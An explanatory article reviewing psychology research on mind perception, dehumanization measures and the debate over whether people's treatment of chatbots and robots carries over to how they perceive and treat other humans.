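# Does Using AI Change How People See Other People's Minds?

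## What it means to see a mind in someone

Mind perception means judging what mental capacities another being has, such as whether it can think, plan or feel pain. People make these judgments all the time about strangers, babies and pets, mostly without noticing. The judgments affect how people treat others, because people hesitate to hurt a being they believe can suffer and blame one they believe could have chosen otherwise. People can now also make these judgments about conversational AI systems, which talk fluently and often warmly, and psychologists have begun to test whether using them changes how people see one another.

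Customer service shows how that might happen. A customer writes to a shop about a parcel that never arrived. A chatbot apologises and asks sensible questions, but it cannot issue the refund, so the system transfers the chat to a human employee. The customer, who was civil to the chatbot, is curt with the employee. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, describe this sequence as typical, with chatbots taking the basic inquiries and people taking the complex ones. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, found that human workers took over about 65% of 11,069 chats that an AI system handled under human supervision at the Chinese retailer Alibaba in August 2024.

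### Four things that could change

Suppose the chatbot did contribute to the curtness. The customer may now have a lower view of humans in general, and rate people's capacity for emotion slightly lower than they did that morning. Or the customer may see less mind in this one employee, as if the employee were reading from a script, and think of everyone else as before. The customer may also grant the employee less moral standing, which means counting morally for one's own sake. A customer could accept that the employee has feelings and still treat an insult to the employee as a trivial wrong. Finally, only the customer's conduct may have changed.

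Researchers need different questions to detect each of these, and the answers can differ. A customer who insults an employee to hurt them is keenly aware of the employee's mind, since an insult only hurts someone who can feel it. Another customer may think of call-centre staff as machinery and still say please and thank you out of habit. Studies of dehumanization, which means seeing or treating a person as less than fully human, have sometimes measured one of the four and drawn conclusions about another.

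### Agency and experience

Psychologists long assumed that beings differ only in how much mind they have. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) tested this assumption in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* with a web survey about thirteen characters. Seven were living humans: a 7-week-old fetus, a five-month-old infant, a five-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot that engages people through gaze, facial expression and babbling.

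Respondents saw a photograph and a short description of each character. They then chose one survey about one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain or exercising self-restraint. They compared all 78 possible pairs of characters, marking on a five-point scale which of the two had more of the capacity. Six other surveys replaced the capacity with a personal judgment, such as which character it would be more painful to harm. Gray and colleagues analyzed 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people, whom they recruited through links on psychology websites. The sample was large but far from representative of humanity, as it was 64% female, 78% white and 70% Christian, with an average age of 30.

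The researchers averaged the ratings for each character and used factor analysis to find capacities that rose and fell together across the thirteen. The capacities fell into two groups. Experience, the capacity to feel, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy, and it accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings. Agency, the capacity to plan, choose, remember and act on purpose, included self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought, and it accounted for another 8%. Hunger belongs almost wholly to experience and self-control almost wholly to agency, but consciousness and thought are nearly as closely related to one group as to the other. Researchers also disagree about the number of dimensions. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) lists studies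 that found one, two or three.

Respondents rated themselves and other adults highest on both agency and experience. According to Harvard University's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), they saw the infant as full of feeling but not accountable for its actions, and God as the reverse, an agent with little capacity to feel. They gave the fetus and the man in a vegetative state little agency and middling experience, and the dead woman neither. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) reports that the dog resembled the infant, with high experience and low agency. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) report that Kismet's agency fell between that of the chimpanzee and that of the five-year-old girl, while its experience was about the same as the dead woman's. Respondents thought Kismet had almost no capacity to feel, even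 though the survey had introduced it as sociable and shown its expressive face.

Of the two dimensions, agency was more closely related to judgments of responsibility, and experience to judgments about protection from harm. Gray and colleagues report these relationships as correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. How much respondents thought a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with its agency and 0.22 with its experience. Their reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with its experience and 0.26 with its agency. They also liked a character more, and were more willing to save it from destruction, the more agency or experience it had.

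Each of these correlations rests on thirteen data points, one per character, and the characters range from a frog to God. The correlations show how people sort very different beings, but they provide much less evidence of how a person distinguishes one accountant from another, which is closer to what happens when a customer meets an employee. The method is also limited for studying AI's effects on people, because every rating compared two characters. If respondents had come to see less mind in all thirteen at once, the survey would not have detected the change.

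Ladak and colleagues avoided that problem by using scales from 0 to 100. They asked 975 people, matched to the US population by age, sex and ethnicity, to rate 26 entities, 14 of them AI systems. They measured each judgment with two questions. For moral standing, these were how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserves.

| Average rating, 0 to 100 | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human |
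|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, a robot puppy: 22 | Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy: 39 | 94 |
| Experience | Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner: 5 | Jennie: 17 | 97 |
| Responsibility for harm | Roomba: 23 | Tesla's self-driving car: 55 | 94 |
| Moral standing | Roomba: 18 | Jennie: 36 | 95 |

The perceived gap between machines and people is widest for experience. Moral standing needs its own measure because it does not simply follow from perceived experience. Participants rated ChatGPT no more capable of pleasure and pain than a rock, yet they thought harming it was somewhat worse than harming a rock. Among the AI systems, perceived experience still predicts moral standing, with more than twice the weight of perceived agency.

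These participants judged a picture and two sentences of text. Contact seems to raise the ratings. Ladak and colleagues cite an experiment in which people credited ChatGPT with more agency and more experience after seeing its replies to three short prompts. The wording of the question matters at least as much. In one national survey, only 10% of Americans said ChatGPT was sentient. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 67% of another US sample attributed some level of consciousness to it. A person can believe that ChatGPT isn't sentient and still attribute "some level" of consciousness to it, since that can mean very little. The second survey, by the psychologists Colombatto and Fleming, also found that frequent users attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT, a result that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats. This correlation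 would also appear if people who already sense a mind in ChatGPT enjoy using it more.

### Why people see minds in machines

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, including a mind, to something that is not human. People can do this whether or not the thing has a mind, and *Sentient AI in robots and agents* warns against treating users' impressions as evidence that it does. The most widely used explanation of anthropomorphism comes from *On seeing human* (2007), in which the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed that three factors determine when it occurs.

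One factor is people's knowledge of human minds, especially their own, which they draw on when something reminds them of a human. Eyes or a voice can be enough, according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*. Another factor is the wish to understand and predict. An unpredictable device becomes easier to deal with when its owner assumes it wants something, and *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* adds that people do this more when uncertainty makes them anxious or when prediction matters to them. The last factor is the need for company. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told people that they were likely to end up alone, and those people then ascribed more mind to technological devices. It also cites work suggesting that the desire to form connections is a stronger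 predictor than loneliness itself.

A warm chatbot engages all three. It uses language, which only humans did until recently. Its next reply is hard to predict, and it is available at any hour to someone who wants to talk.

People can also behave socially toward a machine without believing it has a mind. In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford ran experiments under the name "computers are social actors". Users returned a computer's politeness, applied gender stereotypes to it and favoured a computer on their own team. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) recounts that they did so while denying that a computer warranted such treatment.

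In the best-known experiment, from 1994, students studied a set of facts on a desktop computer and took a test. The computer then displayed their score and praise for its own teaching. Ten students evaluated the computer on the same machine, and ten did so on an identical machine in another room. Evaluations averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, much as people speak more kindly of a teacher when the teacher asks. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both groups.

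Heyselaar proposes that people respond socially to a new technology until they get used to it. This conflicts with the original theory, in which the response is automatic and does not depend on experience. The replication may also have failed for other reasons. Heyselaar notes that people today may assume that all computers share data, so participants may have been polite in both rooms. The procedure also deliberately avoided humanlike features. The computer had no voice and never called itself "I", whereas current chatbots can speak and call themselves "I". The experiment therefore leaves open how people respond to chatbots, but it is a good reason to doubt that social behaviour toward machines is fixed in human nature.

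### Describing a change

Four terms recur in the research on whether any of this affects people's views of other people.

Assimilation happens when people's judgment of one thing moves toward their judgment of something they have just considered. If people rate human capacity for feeling at 90 out of 100 and a chatbot's at 20, and after thinking about the chatbot they rate humans at 85, the human rating has assimilated. Contrast is the opposite, such as a rise from 90 to 94. Kim and McGill give an everyday example of assimilation, in which people who have just thought about a politician caught in a scandal trust politicians in general less. Their example of contrast is that people rate themselves as less athletic after comparing themselves with the basketball player Michael Jordan. Kim and McGill adopt an account in which assimilation occurs when the example seems typical enough to count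 as part of the category, and contrast occurs when the example is so extreme that people compare against it instead.

Assimilation toward an AI lowers ratings of humans only because the AI is rated lower to begin with. Contrast with an AI would raise ratings of humans, but adults already scored 97 out of 100 for experience in the ratings by Ladak and colleagues, which leaves almost no room for a rise and plenty for a fall. Studies that use such scales can miss a rise for this reason alone.

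Spillover is any effect that dealing with an AI has on how a person later judges or treats other people. If 60% of customers thank the employee when their first contact was a human, and 50% do when it was a chatbot, the spillover is minus ten percentage points. The term covers both positive and negative effects, whatever their cause. Theories disagree about how behavior toward machines might carry over to people.

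The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals within a group vary. With averages of 90 and 85 and a standard deviation of 20, d is 5/20, or 0.25. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 60% of the higher group score above the lower group's average, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. Ladak and colleagues call a d of 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In Heyselaar's replication, d was −0.03, or practically zero.

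### Conduct is weak evidence about perceived mind

A change in how people treat someone does not by itself show a change in how they see that person's mind. In 954 of the Alibaba chats, for example, monitoring software called in a human worker because it had detected frustration or doubt in the customer's messages. Wang and colleagues compared these with similar chats that humans had handled from the start. Customers rated the service in the transferred chats 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale, and those chats took 41% longer. The workers also sent fewer messages and took less initiative in looking for a solution. A customer could be curt because they were already angry and the worker made little effort, even if their view of the worker's mind had not changed.

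In 4,879 other chats, the software brought in an employee because the AI system could not handle the problem. Those customers had also dealt with the AI first, but their ratings did not differ detectably from those of customers served only by humans. Contact with an AI therefore cannot explain the drop by itself. Service ratings are also a rough proxy for how a customer treats an employee, and the study did not measure what customers thought the employee could feel. To show that customers were curt because they saw less of a mind in the employee, a researcher would have to ask them directly what they thought the employee could feel, and compare customers who were equally frustrated when the employee took over.

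## How dehumanization came to be measured, and the dispute over the measures

Since about 2000, psychologists have used questionnaires to ask people what others can feel, at first about foreigners, immigrants and criminals. Researchers who study AI later borrowed these questionnaires, so the dispute over them also applies to AI research. Critics think many of the questionnaires measure how much people dislike someone and are a poor measure of how human they think that person is.

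### Withholding complex emotions

Older theories of dehumanization dealt mainly with war and genocide. Leyens, Paladino and colleagues (2000) proposed a much milder form in *The emotional side of prejudice*. Most people think that animals share our primary emotions, such as fear and happiness, and that only humans have secondary emotions, such as hope and remorse. Leyens and colleagues suggested that people associate secondary emotions mainly with their own group and may even deny them to other groups. Psychologists call this infrahumanization.

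In the basic experiment, people chose the emotions that best described each group. The first participants included students from the Canary Islands and from mainland Spain, two groups that tended to dislike each other. *Psychological essentialism and the differential attribution of uniquely human emotions* (2001), by the same research group, reports that people attributed more of the pleasant secondary emotions to their ingroup, whether it had high or low status. A second study found that they also attributed more of the unpleasant ones to it.

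The second result was the important one because participants attributed both hope and remorse to their own group. People who merely favoured their own group would have attributed the hope to themselves and the remorse to the others. Researchers took the result as evidence that infrahumanization was distinct from dislike.

According to *Emotional prejudice, essentialism, and nationalism* (2003), the effect does not occur when participants learn an outgroup member's full name or take that person's perspective. So a change in how people rate "humans in general" may not carry over to how they see a colleague they know.

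### Animals and machines

Haslam (2006), in *Dehumanization*, argued that most earlier theories had not defined the humanness that people are denied, and distinguished two meanings of it. Uniquely human traits separate people from animals. They include refinement, self-control, moral sensibility and higher reasoning. Human nature traits are central to being human whether or not animals share them, just as wings are central to being a bird although other creatures have them. They include emotion, warmth, curiosity and a will of one's own. In three studies, Haslam and colleagues asked people to rate personality traits for both meanings. Traits that scored high on one did not tend to score high on the other.

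Animalistic dehumanization means seeing a person as lacking uniquely human traits, such as self-control and refinement, and so as like an animal. Mechanistic dehumanization means seeing a person as lacking human nature, and so as cold, rigid and unfeeling, like a machine. Haslam links the animalistic form to disgust and to conflict between ethnic groups, and the mechanistic form to indifference and to fields such as medicine and technology. The mechanistic form also appears between individuals. Undergraduates credited themselves with more human nature than the average student, but not with more uniquely human traits. The mechanistic form doesn't require hostility either. In a test of automatic associations, people linked businesspeople with machines and artists with animals.

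The mechanistic form is the obvious one to look for when studying the effects of AI. A customer who thinks an employee is reading from a script sees the employee as lacking warmth and a will of their own, but probably has no opinion about the employee's refinement. However, the two forms do not correspond exactly to agency and experience. Seeing someone as a machine means denying that they have experience and that they act from their own will, which is part of agency, but not that they can reason and control themselves.

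### A brain-imaging study

Also in 2006, the psychologists Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske used brain scans to look for dehumanization, rather than relying on a questionnaire. They scanned ten people viewing 48 photographs of members of various social groups. *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* (Bastian, Denson and Haslam, 2013) reports that the medial prefrontal cortex, which typically responds to people but not objects, did not respond to groups such as homeless people and drug addicts. The insula and amygdala did respond, in a pattern consistent with disgust.

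Harris and Fiske concluded that people may perceive such groups as less than human. Ten people is a very small sample, and inferring a thought from activity in a brain region is risky because the same region takes part in many kinds of thinking. Disgust also complicates the result, because viewers were disgusted by the same groups whose minds they seemed to disregard.

### The "Ascent of Man" slider

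Some people dehumanize others openly. Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues (2015), in *The Ascent of Man*, mention football fans who throw bananas at black players, and argue that lists of emotions and traits are too subtle to capture this. They showed participants the popular drawing of human evolution, in which five silhouettes run from an ape-like ancestor to an upright modern human. For each group, participants used a slider to rate how "evolved" they considered its average member, from 0 at the ape end to 100 at the human end. Kteily and Bruneau concede, in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Conversation With Nour Kteily and Emile Bruneau*, that the drawing is wrong about how evolution works, but they use it because it matches laypeople's ideas of advancement.

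In the first study, 172 Americans rated 13 groups. They rated Europeans and Japanese people about the same as Americans, but Arabs 10.6 points lower and Muslims 14.0 points lower. The instructions told participants that some people seem "no different than lower animals", which might have encouraged low ratings, so Kteily and colleagues gave the slider to 96 other people with no instructions. The ratings hardly differed.

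Another study tested whether slider ratings predict attitudes and behavior. Among 130 Americans, those who placed Arabs lower on the slider gave them fewer visas from an imaginary quota. They also reacted with less anger and compassion to a story in which two teenagers shoplift and the police take away only the Arab one, and they gave less of a real 50-cent bonus to civilian victims of drone strikes. The slider still predicted the visas and the reactions to the story after the researchers accounted for dislike, which they measured with a "feeling thermometer", a scale from very cold to very warm.

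The same study tested how stable the measures were by having 57 participants answer again four months later. The correlation between first and second scores was 0.60 for the slider, 0.46 for infrahumanization, 0.24 for human nature traits and −0.02 for uniquely human traits. On this last measure, a person's first score did not predict the second. Some instability is tolerable in experiments that compare two randomly assigned groups on one day, but it is a more serious problem for studies that track how individuals change over weeks.

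### The instruments that AI researchers borrowed

The slider is one of three instruments that recur in experiments on AI. It is quick and easy to understand, but it runs from ape to human and doesn't include machines, so someone who had come to see people as robotic might not know where to move it.

Another measure is the ten-item mind attribution scale that Kozak, Marsh and Wegner published in 2006. Participants rate how far they agree with statements about a person's emotion (such as whether the person can experience pain or has complex feelings), intention (whether the person has goals) and thinking (whether the person has a good memory). This scale comes closest to measuring agency and experience. It also has an advantage in the dispute over dislike, because saying that someone can feel pain is neither a compliment nor an insult.

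Bastian and colleagues used an eight-item scale in their 2013 research on criminals. Participants read about a fraud, a violent crime or a case of child molestation, and rated statements about the offender from 1, "not at all", to 7, "extremely so". Four items concern human nature:

- open-minded and able to think clearly
- emotional, responsive and warm
- superficial, with no depth
- mechanical and cold, like a robot

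The other four concern human uniqueness:

- refined and cultured
- rational, logical and intelligent
- lacking self-restraint, like an animal
- unsophisticated

The researchers reverse the scores on the favourable items, so that the whole scale measures how much humanness people deny the offender. More dehumanization went with harsher punishment. All eight items rose and fell together instead of separating into Haslam's two forms, so Bastian and colleagues combined them into one score. A study that reports only such a combined score cannot show whether people saw someone as a machine or as an animal.

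Bastian and colleagues also checked whether dislike explained their results. They asked 120 Americans how much they liked and respected the offender, and controlling for the answers did not change the results in any important way. But this was a weak test, because the average answer was 1.31 on a seven-point scale. Nearly everyone answered at or near the bottom, and answers that vary so little cannot explain much.

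### What half a point means

Differences on these scales are often small. Suppose people who have used a chatbot rate others' capacity to feel at 5.5 out of 7, and people who have not used one rate it at 6.0. Both groups still think people feel a great deal. The half-point difference is about 8% of the distance from 1 to 7, but it doesn't mean the first group thinks people are 8% less human, because the scale has no true zero and the step from 6 to 5 may not represent the same change in opinion as the step from 3 to 2.

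The average also doesn't show who changed. Everyone may have shifted slightly, or one person in six may have dropped by three points while the rest didn't change. The second case would be much more worrying for the people who deal with that one person.

Whether half a point is large depends on how much people's scores normally vary. In the first two studies by Bastian and colleagues, the standard deviations were 1.15 and 1.12, so a half-point difference would be an effect size (d) of about 0.44. About 67% of the higher-scoring group would then score above the other group's average. If people agreed more closely, as they might about ordinary humans, the same half-point would give a larger d even though opinions had changed no more. An effect size alone also doesn't show that anyone will treat others worse.

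### The critique: undesirable traits are human too

The psychologist Harriet Over has raised a more basic objection, building on an observation by the philosopher Kate Manne and the psychologist Paul Bloom. Nazi propaganda compared Jews to vermin, but it also called them corrupt, treacherous and criminally minded, which are faults people don't attribute to vermin. Over argues that people who describe their victims this way see them as human and hate them for human vices. She also points out that laboratory studies mostly asked about agreeable human traits such as warmth, civility and rationality, so anyone who dislikes a group will rate it low on these, whatever they think of its humanity.

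The Bastian scale illustrates the problem. Each of its human qualities is a compliment and each of its nonhuman ones is an insult.

Enock, Flavell and colleagues (2021) tested the objection in *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics*. They first asked 30 people how much each of 60 traits applies to humans compared with other species, robots and angels. A score of 50 meant that only humans have the trait, 0 that both have it equally, and −50 that only the other being has it.

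| Trait | Humans compared with other species | With robots | With angels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 5.8 | 37.6 | −2.4 |
| Jealous | 23.4 | 40.6 | 39.8 |
| Corrupt | 39.0 | 28.8 | 42.3 |
| Rational | 23.3 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Efficient | 7.3 | −21.6 | 4.3 |

Jealousy distinguishes humans from robots at least as well as warmth does. The scores also change depending on what humans are compared with, which led Enock and colleagues to suspect that Haslam found two meanings of humanness because he asked two different questions.

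They then ran seven experiments with 130 people each, in which participants rated supporters and opponents of Brexit, UK nationals and immigrants, or people with and without criminal convictions. The trait lists contained good and bad qualities that were equally human. Participants gave the outgroup less of the good qualities and generally more of the bad ones, whereas dehumanization should have led them to give it less of both. In the Brexit experiment that used traits robots lack, participants rated the opposing camp as less generous and warm but more jealous and spiteful, and the overall ratings of the two camps did not differ detectably.

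Yet the same people placed their opponents at 70.0 on the slider and their own side at 90.7, so the slider and the trait ratings produced different results for the same groups. The gap in liking was much wider, with opponents rated 29.7 and their own side 79.0. Low slider scores may partly be an emphatic way of expressing dislike, although these results do not establish that.

*Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution* (Enock, Tipper and Over, 2021) challenges the earlier argument from unpleasant emotions as well. Remorse is unpleasant to feel but reflects well on the person who feels it, so people who attribute more remorse to their own group may simply be flattering it. In six experiments with the usual pleasant and unpleasant emotions, the researchers broadly reproduced the infrahumanization effect. In six more, they sorted the emotions by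 whether they are kind or unkind toward others, and participants gave outgroups fewer of the kind human emotions and more of the unkind ones. The same pattern appeared in a thirteenth experiment with groups the researchers had created, so old grievances could not explain it.

### The replies

Vaes responded in *Dehumanization after all*, using the same 60 traits but a different calculation. In two studies, 127 UK residents each rated how typical every trait was of UK nationals and of immigrants, how good or bad it was, and how human it was. One study compared humans with other species, and the other compared them with robots. For each participant, Vaes then calculated whether the traits they rated as typical of a group were also those they considered most human, after statistically controlling for how good or bad they thought the traits were.

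This method uses each person's own idea of what is human, whereas Enock and colleagues relied on ratings by 30 other people. It showed a difference between UK nationals and immigrants. In the comparison with other species, typicality and humanness correlated at 0.08 for UK nationals and −0.03 for immigrants (d = 0.68). In the comparison with robots, the correlations were 0.04 and roughly zero (d = 0.28). Participants associated immigrants with better traits than UK nationals overall, probably because most participants were on the political left, so dislike of immigrants cannot easily explain the result.

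Vaes shows that trait ratings can reveal dehumanization apart from dislike. However, studies that used only desirable traits still can't separate the two, and Vaes agrees that short, fixed lists are risky. The effect was also weakest for the mechanistic form of dehumanization, which is the most relevant to AI. For that form, the undesirable traits that participants considered typical of immigrants tended to be ones they thought less distinctively human, while the desirable traits showed practically no difference.

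Brain imaging offers some support for the slider. In *Denying humanity*, Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged ten groups, including Europeans, Muslims and rats. Brain responses during slider ratings differed from those during ratings of dislike, so people do something different when they answer the two questions, though dislike could still affect both answers.

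In *Normative Dehumanization and the Ordinary Concept of a True Human*, the philosopher Ben Phillips questions the critique's assumption that seeing someone as a corrupt human means seeing them as fully human. Phillips argues that "human" has two senses. Descriptive dehumanization means regarding someone as less than fully human in the biological sense. Normative dehumanization means regarding someone as less than a "true human" because they lack a deep commitment to good moral values. In an earlier experiment, participants tended to agree that an evil man called Jim was biologically human but not a true human, and that the reverse was true of a kind alien called Xanthon. On this view, Nazis could have seen Jews as both members of the human species and subhuman.

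Bloom replied that this makes every serious moral criticism count as dehumanization, since calling someone evil implies that they fall short of the ideal person. Phillips therefore tested whether "true human" just means "good" or "likeable". In one study, 305 people read about a man who was morally perfect, well-meaning but fallible, or evil. They felt slightly warmer toward the perfect man than the fallible one (66.8 against 59.3 out of 100), but rated the fallible man much higher on being a true human (83.8 against 61.3). They also thought the fallible man was more capable of emotion, and Phillips suggests that perfect virtue seems robotic. In another study, 112 people rated twelve groups, from firefighters to serial killers. Ratings of true humanness predicted the wish to attack a group even after Phillips accounted for dislike, but predicted the wish to avoid it less strongly.

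These results show that "true human" does not simply mean "someone I like". It is less clear how often people think this way unprompted, because the instructions told participants that by a "deeper way of thinking" some members of our species do not count as true humans. The distinction still matters for interpreting a humanness score. A person who seems dishonest may score lower because others doubt their values, even though nobody doubts that they can feel pain.

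### What a study of AI would have to show

The most informative test uses traits for which dislike and mechanistic dehumanization would produce different ratings. If contact with an AI changed how people rate an employee, ratings on the four kinds of trait that Enock and colleagues used for robots would be as follows.

| Traits | If people only like the employee less | If people see the employee as more machine-like |
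|---|---|---|
| Warm, generous | Fall | Fall |
| Jealous, bitter | Rise | Fall |
| Efficient, calm | Fall | Stay the same or rise |
| Cold, inflexible | Rise | Rise |

The traits in the first and last rows don't distinguish between the two explanations, and most scales contain traits of these kinds. So if people in a study rate an employee as less warm and more cold, the result shows very little about which explanation is right. If they also rate the employee as less capable of jealousy and no less efficient, lower liking is a poor explanation.

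A study should also measure liking directly, on a scale where the answers can vary, and show that the change in perceived humanness remains after accounting for liking. An imperfect measure can't account for all of liking's influence, so this check works best alongside the mixed traits. It also helps to ask about specific capacities, such as feeling pain or having goals, because they imply less praise or blame than "refined" and are less open to the moral reading that Phillips describes.

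People frustrated by a chatbot may give lower ratings to whatever they rate next, so researchers need to check separately for general negativity. They could use an equally frustrated comparison group and also ask participants to rate something unrelated, such as a dog or a brand of coffee. If those ratings fall as much as the ratings of people, the study has probably measured mood rather than dehumanization.

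## The claim that conduct toward machines carries over to people

Long before machines could talk, people worried that cruelty to lesser beings would make people crueler to one another. In his eighteenth-century lectures on ethics, Immanuel Kant discussed a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work. Kant believed that only beings who reason and choose for themselves have moral standing, so the man does not wrong the dog. But Kant thought the man damages his own humanity, because cruelty to animals makes a person harsher toward other people. According to the philosopher Michael Cholbi, Kant therefore opposed working animals beyond their natural capacities and killing them for sport.

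Darling (2012), a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, applies the argument to robotic companions in *Extending legal protection to social robots*. Darling gives the example of parents who stop a toddler from kicking a robot pet. They want to protect an expensive toy, but they also fear that the child will see little difference between kicking the robot and kicking a cat or another child. Darling suggests that society might one day protect such robots with laws like those against animal abuse. Sweeney (2022), in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, quotes the writer David Levy's warning that children who watch their parents scream at a robot may come to think it acceptable to treat people that way.

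### Which premises are empirical

Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, sets out the argument in three steps:

1. Regularly mistreating robots that seem able to feel makes people more likely to treat humans badly.
2. People ought to avoid doing things that make them more likely to treat humans badly.
3. So people ought to avoid mistreating such robots.

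Step 2 is a moral claim, which Flattery assumes. Step 1 is empirical and depends on two smaller claims. One is that lifelike robots provoke moral reactions such as pity, even in people who believe that the robot feels nothing. The other is that repeatedly suppressing these reactions weakens them, and that people then also react less when a human suffers.

There is decent evidence that people pity robots. Darling describes a US military test of a robot, modelled on a stick insect, that cleared landmines by stepping on them and lost a leg each time. The colonel in command stopped the test because he found it inhumane. Darling also ran a workshop in which groups played with robot baby dinosaurs for about 45 minutes. When Darling told them to destroy the dinosaurs, everyone refused. The workshop was not a controlled experiment, and some people may just have disliked breaking a nice toy in front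 of others. But Flattery also cites experiments in which people were more reluctant to hit or switch off robots that simulated intelligence and emotion.

The evidence that pity wears down is much weaker. Flattery knows of no study showing that treating robots badly causes people to treat humans badly. The closest evidence concerns animals. *Kate Darling on robot ethics* (Zuckerman, 2013) reports Darling's point that some US states investigate possible child abuse when someone reports animal abuse in a household, because the two tend to occur together. Sweeney replies that this is only a correlation. A person with little empathy may hurt both animals and children without either habit causing the other. Flattery concedes that research has not established the direction of causation, but suggests that abusing animals could still worsen an existing lack of empathy. That is plausible but also untested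 for robots.

Sweeney also doubts that pity for a robot works like pity for an animal. Sweeney thinks people treat a social robot as a mechanical object with a fictional character laid over it. Filmgoers can cry at a character's death and laugh about it minutes later, because they know nobody died. If robots are like fiction, violent video games are a better comparison than animal cruelty, and the evidence on games is mixed. Flattery cites a 2020 resolution by the American Psychological Association that links violent games to more aggression and less empathy, and a study that found no such link. Sweeney cites research in which adolescents who played computer games had better mental health and were closer to their families. This finding is also a correlation, so it has the same weakness as the evidence on animal cruelty.

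Even if conduct toward machines carries over to people, protecting robots may not be the best response. Flattery points out that the argument gives people a reason to avoid building robots that seem able to feel. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson worries that treating robots as similar to humans dehumanizes people and diverts care from them. So people who want to protect humans disagree about whether kindness to machines would help.

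### Children and a made-up word

Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, note that parents suspect their children of picking up bad conversational habits from voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and that earlier researchers had called for a "politeness mode". To test whether habits transfer to people at all, Hiniker and colleagues taught 22 children aged five to ten a word that none of them could have learned elsewhere.

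Each child chatted with an animated agent on a tablet while a hidden researcher supplied its replies. The agent said that it sometimes began to speak very slowly and that saying "bungo" would remind it to speed up. Fourteen children used the word the first time the agent slowed down, and the other eight learned it after one to three reminders. Each child then talked to a second agent, a parent and a researcher they had not met before. All three slowed down at some point, and nobody prompted the child to use the word. Parents repeated the exercise at home.

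| Partner | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| Second agent | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Parent in the lab | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| Unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |
| Parent at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |

The children also used the word differently depending on whom they were talking to. They said it matter-of-factly to the agents, but 11 of the 13 who used it with their parents did so playfully, and several parents described it as an inside joke. One girl grinned and told her mother, "You're not a robot, mama!" When the researcher spoke slowly, most children waited patiently for each question to end, although some smirked or glanced at their parent. Apparently, they noticed the slow speech but decided that the word was not appropriate with the researcher.

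Hiniker and colleagues conclude that children learn such routines easily but are selective about where they use them. But the experiment had only 22 children, so a result of 18% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 40%. Every child also met the researcher after the parent, so some may have tired of the game. The word "bungo" is neither rude nor kind, so a child who learns to say it has not learned to boss anyone around. The study also did not measure whether the children's view of other people's minds changed. Hiniker told GeekWire that voice assistants might still influence children's habits in subtle ways.

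Writers on both sides have cited this study for more than it shows. Sweeney mentions it as possible evidence that conversational habits learned from agents don't carry over to people, although most of the children used the word with a parent. Others cite it as evidence that aggression toward assistants spreads to people, although the study did not measure aggression.

### A robot that admits mistakes

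A machine's behavior might also change how people treat one another, regardless of how they treat the machine. *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 153 people in 51 groups. In each group, three people and a small humanoid robot played 30 rounds of a tablet game in which each player built a railway route. A group won a round only if all four players completed their routes. The researchers rigged the game so that every player, including the robot, failed twice.

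The groups differed only in what the robot said at the end of each round. In some groups it made "vulnerable" remarks, which included admitting its mistakes ("Sorry guys, I made the mistake this round"), telling personal stories and making corny jokes. In others it made neutral remarks about the game, such as how many rounds the team had completed. In the rest it said nothing.

Participants with the vulnerable robot talked for an average of 254 seconds over the whole game, compared with 124 for the neutral robot and 120 for the silent one. The difference between the vulnerable and neutral groups is large (d of roughly 0.9). Most of the talk was between the humans, who spent more time responding to one another as the rounds went on. They also described their groups as more positive and fun, but not more supportive. Both talking robots made the humans' shares of the conversation more equal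 than the silent robot did.

This is good evidence that how a machine behaves can affect how people treat one another while it is in the room. Traeger and colleagues did not test whether the effect lasts after the robot leaves, or whether participants saw more mind in their teammates. The study also does not show that admitting mistakes caused the effect, because the robot told stories and jokes too, and these can give strangers something to talk about whoever tells them.

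### The theory that people practise on AI

Guingrich and Graziano, in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (2024), propose a psychological mechanism by which conduct toward an AI could carry over to people. It does not require the AI to be conscious, only that people respond to it as if it were. It works as follows:

1. A face, a voice or fluent language leads a person to ascribe a mind to the AI, often automatically.
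2. This activates the person's schema for minds. A schema is a mental model that people use to understand something new and decide how to deal with it. People base their schema for other minds partly on their own.
3. The schema overlaps with the one the person uses for humans, so the person responds to the AI much as they would to a human, and learns from what happens.
4. When the person next deals with a human, the same schema becomes active, and the person tends to repeat what they practised.

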